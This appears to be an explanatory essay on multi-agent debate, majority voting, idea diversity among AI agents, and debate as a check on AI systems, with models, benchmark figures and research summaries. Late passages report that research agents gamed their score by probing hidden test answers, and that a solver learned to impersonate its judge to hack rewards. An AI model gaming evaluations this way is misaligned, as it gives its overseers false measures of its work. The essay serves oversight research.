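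0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6

The agent's belief has moved up to 0.67 or down to 0.5, but on average it has not moved at all. The same is true for any starting counts. If the agent has S counts, a share p of them for the right answer, and hears n answers that are each right with probability p, the expected new share is:

(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

A quantity whose expected next value equals its present value is called a martingale, and it has no tendency to rise or fall. This process is Pólya's urn, with colored balls in place of counts. The calculation is the same for the wrong answer because it doesn't depend on which answer is true.

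Discussion can move an individual group toward the right or wrong answer. If the first few answers happen to be right, later ones are more likely to be right too, and the agents become more alike. Early wrong answers make later wrong answers more likely in the same way. Averaged over many debates, however, each agent's accuracy stays at the level set by the model's prior.

Voting works differently. If five agents each answer correctly with probability 0.6, the probability that at least three are right is:

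10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68

If 25 agents answer independently and each is right with probability 0.6, a majority vote is right about 85 percent of the time. But if each agent is right with probability 0.4, a majority vote among five is right only 32 percent of the time. Voting amplifies whichever answer the model favors, so it raises accuracy on questions where that answer is correct and lowers it on the others.

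Holding the vote after a debate gives no further gain in this model. If the five agents read all five first answers and then answer again, their majority is right with probability 0.67, slightly less than without the debate. Each agent is still right 60 percent of the time, but the same random first answers have influenced them all, so their errors are no longer independent.

The martingale result depends on several assumptions:

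- All agents start with the same belief.
- Every agent reads every answer, including its own. With sparser links, agents' beliefs can come apart, and the result may fail for an individual agent.
- All agents answer at the same time.
- Agents give every answer equal weight, whatever reasoning comes with it.

The last assumption is the most doubtful for real debates. An agent that can tell good reasoning from bad should give more weight to right answers, which would tend to raise its accuracy. Experiments are needed to determine whether language models do this.

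### Debate and voting on benchmarks

Choi and colleagues compared the two on seven sets of questions covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, everyday reasoning and human preferences between responses. The table shows average accuracy in percent for groups of five agents.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0 | 62.0 |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
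| Debate, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate with sparse links, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate through a central agent, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |
| Majority vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |

Qwen's deficit came entirely from the two mathematics tests. On arithmetic, the vote was right 99 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups that had debated for two rounds. On the other five tests, two rounds of ordinary debate matched or slightly beat the vote, by an average of 1.3 points. With Llama, the vote won on five of the seven tests. Each test had only 100 to 300 questions, so differences of a point or two could be chance. With three copies of GPT-4, the two methods finished within about 1.5 points of each other on all four tests the researchers tried.

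As the martingale result predicts, the average accuracy of individual agents stayed fairly level from one round of debate to the next on most tests. But debate seems to have lowered accuracy on some tasks. On formal logic, Qwen agents fell from 49 percent in the first round to 40 percent in the fifth. The first exchange may have lowered accuracy more, since Qwen averaged 81 percent on arithmetic when answering alone and only 54 percent in the first round of debate.

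Debate also took more computation in these comparisons, because five agents that debate for two rounds write three times as many answers as five that vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) tested 23 small models, comparing a debate in which three agents each answered three times to a vote among nine independent answers from the same model, so both methods used nine answers. Debate beat a single answer by 3.3 to 6.6 points on three tests, but it had no advantage over the vote. In a separate test of mixed teams, accuracy rose from 84.6 to 87.2 percent between the first round and the second, then stayed level through the fifth.

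Debate can also lead a group to abandon a correct answer that some of its agents already had. *The Cost of Consensus* tested groups of ten debating agents on difficult math problems and compared them with solo agents that reviewed only their own work. With the model Ministral, the solo agents reached the right answer and the debating agents did not on 100 problems, a third of the total. The reverse happened on 6 percent. Of the 100 problems that only the solo agents got right, 96 had at least one correct agent in the first round of debate, and 56 had a correct majority.

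### Why similar models settle on the majority view

The urn model treats answers only as counts. *Multi-LLM Debate* (Estornell and Liu, 2024) uses a richer model in which agents infer an underlying idea from the text they read and answer based on it. The probability an agent gives an idea depends on the product of how well the idea fits the question and how well it explains each of the other agents' answers.

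Because these terms multiply, a few repeated answers can outweigh the question. Suppose the question alone makes the correct idea ten times as probable as a misconception, and each answer that expresses the misconception is twice as probable if the misconception is true. Three such answers favor the misconception by 8 to 1, which isn't enough to outweigh the question. A fourth raises this to 16 to 1, and the agent switches to the misconception. The agent may have counted the same evidence more than once, like the jurors who read one another's votes.

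Estornell and Liu prove that as the number of identical agents grows, the chance that another round will change the agents' most probable idea approaches zero. Adding copies makes the group's initial leaning harder to change without making it more accurate. If many answers are similar, they eventually influence the agents more than the question does. Estornell and Liu also prove that the group's expected accuracy falls as more of its members share a misconception. Adding a model from another company may not help, since different models often make the same errors.

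An agent's expected accuracy never changes in the urn model, but in Estornell and Liu's model agents move to the majority's answer, so those in the minority improve whenever the majority is right. The group still ends up with the same answer it would have reached by voting without discussion.

Estornell and Liu tried three changes to the procedure. The first passes on only the answers that differ most from one another, so that repeated answers have less influence. The second passes on the answers most relevant to the question. In the third, a model lists the errors in each answer, refutes them and writes a corrected version before the other agents see it.

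They tested all three changes together in groups of six agents over ten rounds. On questions that invite common misconceptions, GPT-3.5 scored 61 percent alone, 63 percent with ordinary debate and 69 percent with the changes. On arithmetic, Llama 3 8B scored 25, 33 and 48 percent. The gains over ordinary debate varied widely. On arithmetic, a mixed group of GPT-3.5 and Mistral agents rose from 56 to 68 percent, while a group of only Mistral agents fell by one percentage point. The experiment didn't include a vote for comparison, so it doesn't show that debate with the changes is better than voting.

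### What could give debate a direction

The main case for debate is that a correct argument can be easier to recognize than to find. Someone who could never have discovered a proof may still be able to follow it. Estornell and Liu cite evidence that language models are also often better at evaluating answers than at producing them.

Checking arguments helps only if the agent judges them more accurately than it already answers the question. Suppose the agent in the urn example adds one count for its peer's answer and another for the answer it favors after checking the arguments. If that second answer is right 80 percent of the time, the expected share of counts for the correct answer rises from 0.6 to (3 + 0.6 + 0.8) / 7, or 0.63. If it is right only half the time, the share falls to 0.59. The break-even point is 60 percent, the agent's accuracy before the debate.

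*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a similar private critique to the martingale model and argues that training on debates can make the critique favor the truth. According to *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026), a theorem by Hu and colleagues shows that debate can outperform a majority vote if a correct answer is present at the start, because the exchange can then amplify it.

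Choi and colleagues had Qwen agents keep a correct answer for the rest of the debate once they had given it, to measure how much perfect recognition of correct answers would help. After five rounds, average accuracy was 83 percent, compared with 71 percent for ordinary debate and 77 percent for a vote. Nobody could use this method in practice, because it requires knowing the answers. They also tried a practical substitute in which agents adopted the previous round's majority answer 30 percent of the time. This raised the accuracy of a two-round debate from 73 to 76 percent, still slightly below the vote.

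### Confidence and varied first answers

Stated confidence could also move a group toward the correct answer if agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more often right. In the urn, suppose a right answer adds 1.5 counts and a wrong one adds 1. The expected share of right answers then rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × 4.5/6.5 + 0.4 × 3/6, or about 0.62, and it continues to rise in later rounds.

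In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the use of confidence ratings and more varied first answers in debates between agents. Language models tend to be overconfident, so the researchers trained agents to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 to match their accuracy, and to use the other agents' ratings when revising their answers. To vary the first answers, they had the model produce ten and started the debate with the five that differed most. The table shows average accuracy in percent across six benchmarks.

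| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Majority vote | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Varied first answers, training without confidence | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| Confidence training | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Varied first answers and confidence training | 76.0 | 70.8 |

Using both methods raised scores by 4 to 6 points over ordinary debate but by only about 2 over a vote. The comparison with the vote also gives debate an advantage, because the voting model had no extra training and gave only five answers. Comparing the two kinds of training suggests that confidence itself added about 2 points with Qwen and 1 with Llama. Confidence training also beat the vote on both benchmarks that the researchers had left out of the training.

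Choosing varied answers raised the share of Qwen's debates that began with at least one correct answer from 79 to 91 percent. This gain came mainly from drawing ten answers instead of five, and most of it did not carry over to the final result. A correct answer in the group is of little use if the other agents don't recognize it. In ordinary debates, the variety of the first answers was only weakly related to how much the debate helped, with a correlation of 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

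Zhu and colleagues also found that debate tended to help more on harder benchmarks, where the first answers varied more. On easy questions, the copies mostly agree from the start, so debate can do little except disturb a correct majority.

### Withheld dissent

In *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026) modeled when a correct minority can win over a group. In their model, an agent that disagrees with the majority withholds its own answer and states the majority's with probability c. If it does, it also privately adopts the majority's answer with probability a. Voiced disagreement makes other agents reconsider, and γ is the net rate at which this moves them toward the right answer.

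If nearly everyone starts out wrong, each round multiplies the small correct minority by:

1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

The minority grows when this number is above 1, which requires c to be below a critical rate:

c* = γ / (γ + a)

If a is 0.5 and γ is 0.6, the critical rate is about 55 percent. When agents withhold their dissent 30 percent of the time, the minority grows by 27 percent per round. When they withhold it 80 percent of the time, the minority shrinks by 28 percent per round and the group settles on the wrong answer.

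To test the model, Mansuri and colleagues used a task that psychologists call a hidden profile. Five agents on a hiring panel had to choose the candidate with more positive findings. All five received a briefing that listed three positive findings for the weaker candidate and one for the stronger. A typical agent's private notes added one for the weaker candidate and two for the stronger, so that agent preferred the weaker candidate, four findings to three. The agents could discover that the stronger candidate had more positive findings only by sharing their notes, and each could reveal at most one note per round.

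The researchers ran this task with nine models under different instructions. The further a group's withholding rate was above its critical rate, the less discussion improved on the first vote. Agents withheld less when told that "a lone correct dissent is worth more to this team than agreement". The same pattern appeared on two other benchmarks but was unclear on a third, which required agents to combine facts from several documents.

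In another experiment, software changed the public answers of four of the models. When it replaced every public answer with the majority answer, the gain from discussion almost disappeared. When it published each agent's private answer instead, the gain rose only for GPT-4o mini. The other three models already gave the same answers in public and in private, so withholding private answers had not limited their gains.

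Reasoning models instead tended to adopt the majority's answer privately as well as publicly, and to share notes that supported their own choice. Discussion helped all six tested models more when the researchers turned reasoning off or reduced it to the lowest setting. An agent that reasons better alone can therefore be a worse source of evidence for its group.

Dissent is only part of the explanation, however. Groups recovered from a wrong first majority more often than the equation predicted. These recoveries happened when private notes reached the other agents, a process the equation leaves out. Dissent may prompt an agent to reconsider its answer, but the notes also gave agents new evidence for changing it.

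### Facts lost in discussion

Sharing evidence helps only if agents keep it in the discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through debates about 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news stories. They divided each case into short factual statements, marked those that could change a reader's judgment, and gave each agent some of the facts and a starting position. After each of three rounds, another model checked which facts still appeared in any agent's message.

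By the end of the discussion, groups had lost between 22 and 72 percent of the important facts, depending on the model, the subject and which agents could read which others. GPT-4.1 lost the most. On the news stories, groups in which every agent read every other agent lost 68 percent of the important facts. In a control, GPT-4.1 agents working alone lost only 19 percent over the same number of rounds, so contact with other agents accounts for most of the loss. General statements survived better than specific details.

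Agents may leave out a fact because they have already settled that point, so an omission isn't always harmful. Wan and colleagues therefore tested whether groups also made worse judgments. They chose moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and groups got 19 percent of them wrong. This figure probably overstates the harm, because a group can only match the single model or do worse on cases selected because the model was right, and some of the errors could be random variation.

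In 59 to 76 percent of cases, the group's final majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly. Random answers to these yes-or-no questions would match about half the time, so the prior influenced the outcome but did not determine it.

Instructing agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but did little to preserve the facts. Mixing models seemed to preserve more facts, but mostly because the mixed group included models that lose fewer of them. That group, made up of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, kept 60 percent of the important facts in the news stories, compared with 36 percent for a group of three GPT models. Groups that each used only one of the mixed group's models kept 32, 65 and 72 percent, an average of 56.

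The loss also makes groups easier to mislead. When one agent in a GPT-4.1 group argued from false information, 59 percent of the group's final outputs repeated it. GPT-4.1 had identified all of these falsehoods when it could read the whole news story. Wan and colleagues suggest giving agents a shared record of the evidence. A similar full record prevented most of the losses in Liu's chains of note-writing agents.

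### When discussion beats a vote

On ordinary question sets, comparisons from 2026 with equal budgets show at best a small advantage for debate. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) gave debate and voting the same maximum budget. Debate did only slightly better on average, because it corrected many of the vote's mistakes but introduced almost as many new ones. Debate would be more useful if a system could tell in advance which questions to debate. The paper tried to predict this from three initial votes, which identified questions where debate was safe but not questions where it would help.

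*Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites several studies in which a single long chain of reasoning matched or beat debate with the same budget. One likely reason is that reading other agents' answers uses budget that an agent could have used for its own reasoning.

Discussion has a much clearer advantage over voting on hidden profiles. In the hiring task, most agents start with a briefing and notes that favor the wrong candidate when counted together, and asking the same agent again cannot reveal another agent's notes. Extra votes would only make the wrong result more certain, so discussion can beat voting whatever the budget. It has no such advantage over a single agent that receives all the notes at once, because that agent could count the findings itself.

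Debate can also help when all the agents have the same information, if one of them notices something that the others can verify. The usual prompt tells agents to compare solutions and revise if needed. *When Debate Helps* (2026) instead tells each agent to check its previous answer against the others and name the one agreement or disagreement that matters most for correctness. This directs attention to the step that determines the answer rather than to how many agents support each one.

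Tools such as a calculator or a web search can supply evidence that doesn't come from the model's prior. In the urn example, suppose that instead of a peer's opinion, the agent hears the result of a calculation that is right 95 percent of the time. Its expected share for the right answer rises from 0.6 to (3 + 0.95) / 6, or about 0.66, in one step. Voting would also improve if every agent ran the same calculation. Discussion has the advantage when only one agent thinks to run the calculation or when repeating it would take too many resources, provided the others can easily check the result.

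## Idea generation and research by groups of agents

Researchers need to generate a variety of ideas, then pick the few that deserve time and money. Convergence can harm both steps. Agents that propose versions of one idea leave little to choose from. A judge with the same leanings as the agents may also pick the most familiar idea over the best one.

A simple model shows how the two losses combine. Suppose the value of ideas follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Agents propose N ideas and a judge picks one. On average, the chosen idea beats a typical idea by:

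gain = ρ × √(1 − r) × m(N)

- m(N) is how far the best of N unrelated ideas lies above the average. It is 1.54 for ten ideas and 2.51 for a hundred.
- r is the correlation between the values of any two ideas. It is high when they are versions of one approach that succeed or fail together.
- ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the ideas' true values.

With a perfect judge, ten unrelated ideas yield a gain of 1.54. If r is 0.75, the gain falls to 0.77, and a hundred ideas would yield only 1.25. If ρ is also 0.3, ten ideas yield a gain of 0.23.

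### How varied a group's proposals are

In an early study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto had a model write 4,000 ideas on a topic and found that only about 200 were distinct.

In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how discussion among agents affects the variety of research proposals, using more than 10,000 proposals on 20 topics. In each session, several agents with assigned roles discussed a topic, and the group or an editor agent turned the discussion into one proposal. The researchers ran 50 separate sessions per topic for each kind of group, mostly with DeepSeek V3.

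They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct ideas in a set. Software fills a table, K, with the similarity of every pair of the n proposals. The score is then:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ)

The λs are the eigenvalues of K/n. They add up to 1 and show how evenly the proposals are spread across different meanings. Four unrelated proposals score 4, and four identical ones score 1. Three copies of one idea and one copy of an unrelated one give eigenvalues of 3/4 and 1/4, and a score of 1.75.

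Groups of early-career personas with no leader scored 8.08 for variety, the highest of the five kinds of group, and experts from different fields scored lowest, at 4.65. A judge model rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher overall, at 8.50 out of 10 compared with 7.88 for the juniors', but found the juniors' proposals the most workable. When all the agents talked as equals, senior personas produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so Chen, Tong and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to expertise combined with hierarchy.

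The scores are better for comparing groups than for counting ideas. Fifty proposals would score about 8 if every pair had a similarity of 0.63, and about 4.5 if the similarity were 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to one prompt can be about that similar even when their ideas differ, so a score of 8 doesn't mean that 42 of the 50 proposals were repeats. But five PhD students who compared sets of proposals agreed with the score's ordering 87 percent of the time.

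As groups grew from three agents to seven, the variety score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by group size gives total scores of about 3.1 and 3.3, so the four extra agents added only about 6 percent to the variety. Under the paper's general procedure, a session produces one proposal however many agents take part. The fall in the ratio doesn't show that the agents interfered with one another, because the ratio would have fallen to 0.44 even if the extra agents had changed nothing.

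### Whether the structure or the model is to blame

Chen, Tong and colleagues argue that variety collapses mainly because of how agents interact, not because of a weakness in the model. Their best evidence is that the same model produced a much wider range of proposals in some kinds of group than in others. The ranking of communication structures also held when they replaced DeepSeek V3 with GPT-5.1.

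The timing of contact between agents also affected the discussions. Discussions began with the most variety when agents wrote down their own ideas before reading anyone else's. When agents split into small subgroups that changed every round, they kept criticizing one another's ideas in the later rounds, after ordinary groups had moved toward agreement.

But the same paper contains evidence that the choice of model matters a great deal. When models worked alone, those with stronger post-training wrote a narrower range of proposals, with little gain in quality. GPT-5.1 agents kept to one narrow range of proposals whatever their roles and connections. The paper describes this as a floor that changes to the group's structure could not fully overcome.

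These findings are consistent with each other if the model determines which ideas are likely and the group's structure determines how many of them the group reaches. They don't establish whether the model or the structure has the larger effect, because that would require varying both over a comparable range, and most of the detailed tests used one model. The main comparisons are also between kinds of groups, so they don't show how much variety the discussion itself removed. A control in which agents with the same roles worked alone would show this.

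A single session can also give a misleading impression of variety. The agents' ideas spread out around a stable center over the rounds, but the final proposals from separate sessions still resembled one another. The researchers tested structures only on AI research, where the model's ideas were already more varied than in physics or policy, and they caution that the results may not carry over to mathematics.

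### Agents that test their own ideas

Anthropic has run two projects in which agents carried out the research, so we can check whether variety improved the results. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker, less accurate one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning known methods and reached 0.23. The agents, which shared findings and code, reached 0.97 in five days.

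The agents in one team chose their own starting points, while each agent in the other was given a different research direction. Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven types of method. The agents without assigned directions soon concentrated on a few types, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with assigned directions kept producing more varied ideas, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

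The directions were deliberately vague. Anthropic describes suggesting that one agent use tools for examining a model's internal workings and that another reweight the training data. Preparing specific ideas in advance worked much worse. Claude wrote a large pool of ideas that leaned heavily toward self-training, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but didn't remove it.

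*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a different result. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small models, including sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. The agents again concentrated on a few methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on better answers it had written itself. For power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

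The researchers attribute this to the dominant literature. Each team read the same survey of earlier work, so its agents shared a source as well as a prior. They could also see one another's results. The experiment doesn't separate these influences.

The lack of variety did little visible harm in this project. Scores kept rising while variety stayed flat or fell slightly, and teams that explored more widely did no better. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favors the agents, because only they could learn from each result and because their figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

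Starting each of five agents from a different human idea didn't help either. The team began with more variety, at 1.9 bits of entropy compared with 1.5 (equivalent to 3.7 equally common families of methods instead of 2.8). The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and the final results were no better.

Several features of the projects could explain the conflict. The April directions were vague, while the August agents had to implement a specific idea before they could modify or abandon it. The August agents also had a leaderboard that drew attention to whatever was working. The August problems already had established treatments, so it was reasonable to start with the one most favored in the literature. The April comparison involved only one team in each condition, so its result could be due to chance.

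The cause of convergence also affects how harmful it is. In August, agents working on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) and on overconfident answers switched to preference optimization once it performed better, so they were responding to evidence. Convergence is more likely to do harm when agents settle on a method before trying others, because they may never find out that something else works better.

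Contact between agents can spread useful discoveries even when it reduces variety. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum where agents read one another's results on sycophancy, the agents closed 17.1 percent of the gap to perfect behavior, compared with 23.3 percent with the forum. They ran each version only once, so the difference is only suggestive.

Agents can move away from their default methods when they are required to. In two further runs, the researchers accepted a method only if a judge model found it novel enough. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas scored 36 and 41, about the same as the agents' ordinary winners. The novel methods did at least as well as ordinary ones on the scores the agents were trying to raise. In a separate audit of the trained models' behavior, the novel method did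 much better than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

Chance also affects the results of automated research. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) examined eight runs of a research agent with the same model, task and starting point. The runs leveled off at very different scores, and each mostly kept refining solutions close to those it had already found. A shared prior therefore doesn't always lead to the same result. Several independent runs may explore a wider range of solutions than one long run, even with identical agents.

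### Choosing among proposals

Agents in these projects could test an idea in hours and see a score. Many research questions offer no such feedback, so someone has to judge proposals before anyone has tried them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models judge proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers in the field rated 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher was confident and rated one at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77 percent of the time. The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and most of the others were close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

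Even the 60 percent is weak evidence of skill. If 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best of them would score almost 60 percent on average. However, Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48 to 60 percent when it reasoned for longer, and from 46 to 58 percent when it rated proposals one at a time, which is some evidence against pure luck. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

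The opening model gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. If a judge's scores and the true values are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the judge picks the better of two ideas with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. An accuracy of 60 percent corresponds to a ρ of 0.31, and 77 percent to 0.75. When choosing from a hundred unrelated ideas, the weaker judge picks one that is on average 0.78 standard deviations better than the mean, and the stronger judge picks one that is 1.88 better. A perfect judge would average 0.85 with only three ideas. The real difference between the judges is uncertain because the benchmark contains unusually clear cases and measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong.

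Some of the models' errors were systematic. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question raised their accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

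Human judgment was also unreliable. Across all pairs of proposals written for the same question, researchers agreed with a colleague's preference only 53 percent of the time before discussion and 49 percent after it. Discussion seemed to help only when people felt strongly confident. In those cases, agreement rose from 59 to 68 percent. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher with people from a different discussion pair, so partners giving in to each other can't explain the rise. Sometimes the discussion revealed that one person had misread a proposal.

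Models do much better when someone else chooses the problem and experiments provide feedback. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model interpreted the results. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score, with a likely range of 1.15 to 4.37.

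The same contrast appears in political science. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions.

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature available in 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals, and compared them with what researchers in the same four areas published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the published research but did much worse on concrete approaches. The comparison measures resemblance to human choices, so it would also penalize a good idea that nobody pursued.

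### Mathematics and proof checkers

The strongest evidence that groups of similar agents can do more than repeat what they already believe comes from mathematics. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make the equations produce infinite speeds.

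A computer checked the proof. Proof checkers require proofs to be written in a formal language and accept a step only if it follows from the axioms, earlier results or stated assumptions, so agreement among the agents has no effect on the outcome. If all 10,000 agents share a mistaken belief, a proof that relies on it will fail at the step where the mistake enters. The checker supplies evidence from outside the group, as observations of the world do in a chain of learners.

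With a checker, a large group also needs only one correct proof, whereas a majority vote needs most agents to be right. If each independent attempt has a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, 10,000 attempts have a 99.3 percent chance of including at least one success. In the opening model, a checker brings ρ close to 1 for the question of whether a finished proof is valid.

A checker does not make the attempts independent, however. If every agent takes the same approach, and that approach has an even chance of being unworkable, the group will fail at least half the time, no matter how many agents it has. The group still needs variety, but its agents can try unlikely ideas at little risk because the checker will reject the bad ones.

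It is also unclear how much of the successful approach came from the agents' own search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A proof checker can't settle the dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where its idea came from.

A checker also cannot determine which problems are worth solving, since it accepts proofs of trivial and important theorems alike. Mathematicians had picked out the Navier–Stokes problem long before the agents started. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Partial results are also harder to assess, because an unfinished proof may fail the check even if it contains the crucial idea.

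Most sciences have to rely on weaker checks. The agents in the April project received a score from outside the group, but they found ways to raise it without solving the problem. Some tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest, and some worked out hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Even improvements made without these tricks can be specific to the test. One of the best methods gave no clear improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it on a production-scale model. Ideas that do well on such a score therefore need further testing on data and models that the agents haven't used.

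### The range of human science

Human researchers may also converge if many of them rely on similar AI systems. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but AI adoption was associated with a 4.6 percent reduction in the range of topics studied.

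This is only indirect evidence about language models. The papers span several decades, and much of the AI in them analyzed data rather than suggesting ideas. Scientists may have moved toward topics with large data sets because such tools work best on them. That would narrow the range of research even without a shared prior or conformity. Scientists who adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect their choice of topic.

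Language models could add a more direct cause. If a hundred researchers ask the same model what to work on, each may get a better idea than they would have had alone, but the group may end up with fewer different ideas, which nobody would notice from a single answer.

*Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) proposes a system for this problem. It generates several directions suited to each researcher's profile, then chooses among them for the whole community, based on how well each direction fits the person and how much it overlaps with what others receive. Two people with similar backgrounds could then get different suggestions. However, the system needs someone to make the selection for the whole group, which doesn't happen when researchers consult a chatbot separately.

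## Debate and model panels as checks on AI systems

Proof checkers can't confirm a medical recommendation or a plan for an experiment. People can check such answers, but this gets harder as models come to know more than their supervisors. One proposal is to have a second model look for flaws in an answer and let a person or a weaker model decide which of the two is right. Another is to have a panel of models vote. Both methods work only if the models make different mistakes.

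### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for two agents and a judge who knows less than they do. Each agent answers a question, then the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If so, agents that lie will usually lose, and training agents to win will make them honest.

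One example is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499 primes below a million, one more than there really are. The judge can't count them all. But Alice must also say how many fall in each half of the range, and because the two numbers have to add up to her total, at least one is wrong. Bob points to it, and Alice has to split that half in the same way. After 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

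In multi-agent debate, agents revise their answers after reading one another's, and no agent gains by finding a mistake. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) sorted 100 failed debates of this kind by hand and found that in 65 percent, the agents had reinforced one another's wrong assumptions. In oversight debate, the agents don't need to agree, and one agent wins by exposing the other's mistake. Irving and colleagues let both agents give the same answer so that neither would be forced to lie, but many later experiments assign them opposite answers.

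### Evidence that debate helps

In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs argue about which digit a handwritten image showed. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. It named the right digit 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9 percent of the images. The programs could see the whole image, which stood in for greater intelligence, so their advantage over the judge was more information rather than better reasoning.

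Later experiments replaced the image with a passage of text that only the debaters could read. They usually compared debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters were people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debates between language models helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further. But *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024) found that debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

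*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when debate helps if no information is hidden from the judge. One model solved a coding problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Compared with consultancy, which has no critic, debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of debaters and judges and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. For gpt-oss 20B, one of the judges that debate did not help, the share of correct verdicts that included a check fell from 67–82 percent without a critic to 16–31 percent with one. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message.

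Debate may matter more during training, when a model has thousands of chances to discover what fools the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve math problems, with a weaker model's verdict as the main reward. Without a critic, the solver learned to write text that impersonated the judge, and eventually did so almost every time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic that gained whatever reward the solver lost, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without it, and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

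### When both debaters believe the same thing

Debate can fail if the critic misses a mistake or if the judge rejects a valid objection. Suppose the solver's answer is wrong, the critic misses the mistake with probability m, and the judge rejects a valid objection with probability j. If the judge accepts anything the critic leaves unchallenged, the wrong answer gets through with probability:

m + (1 − m)j

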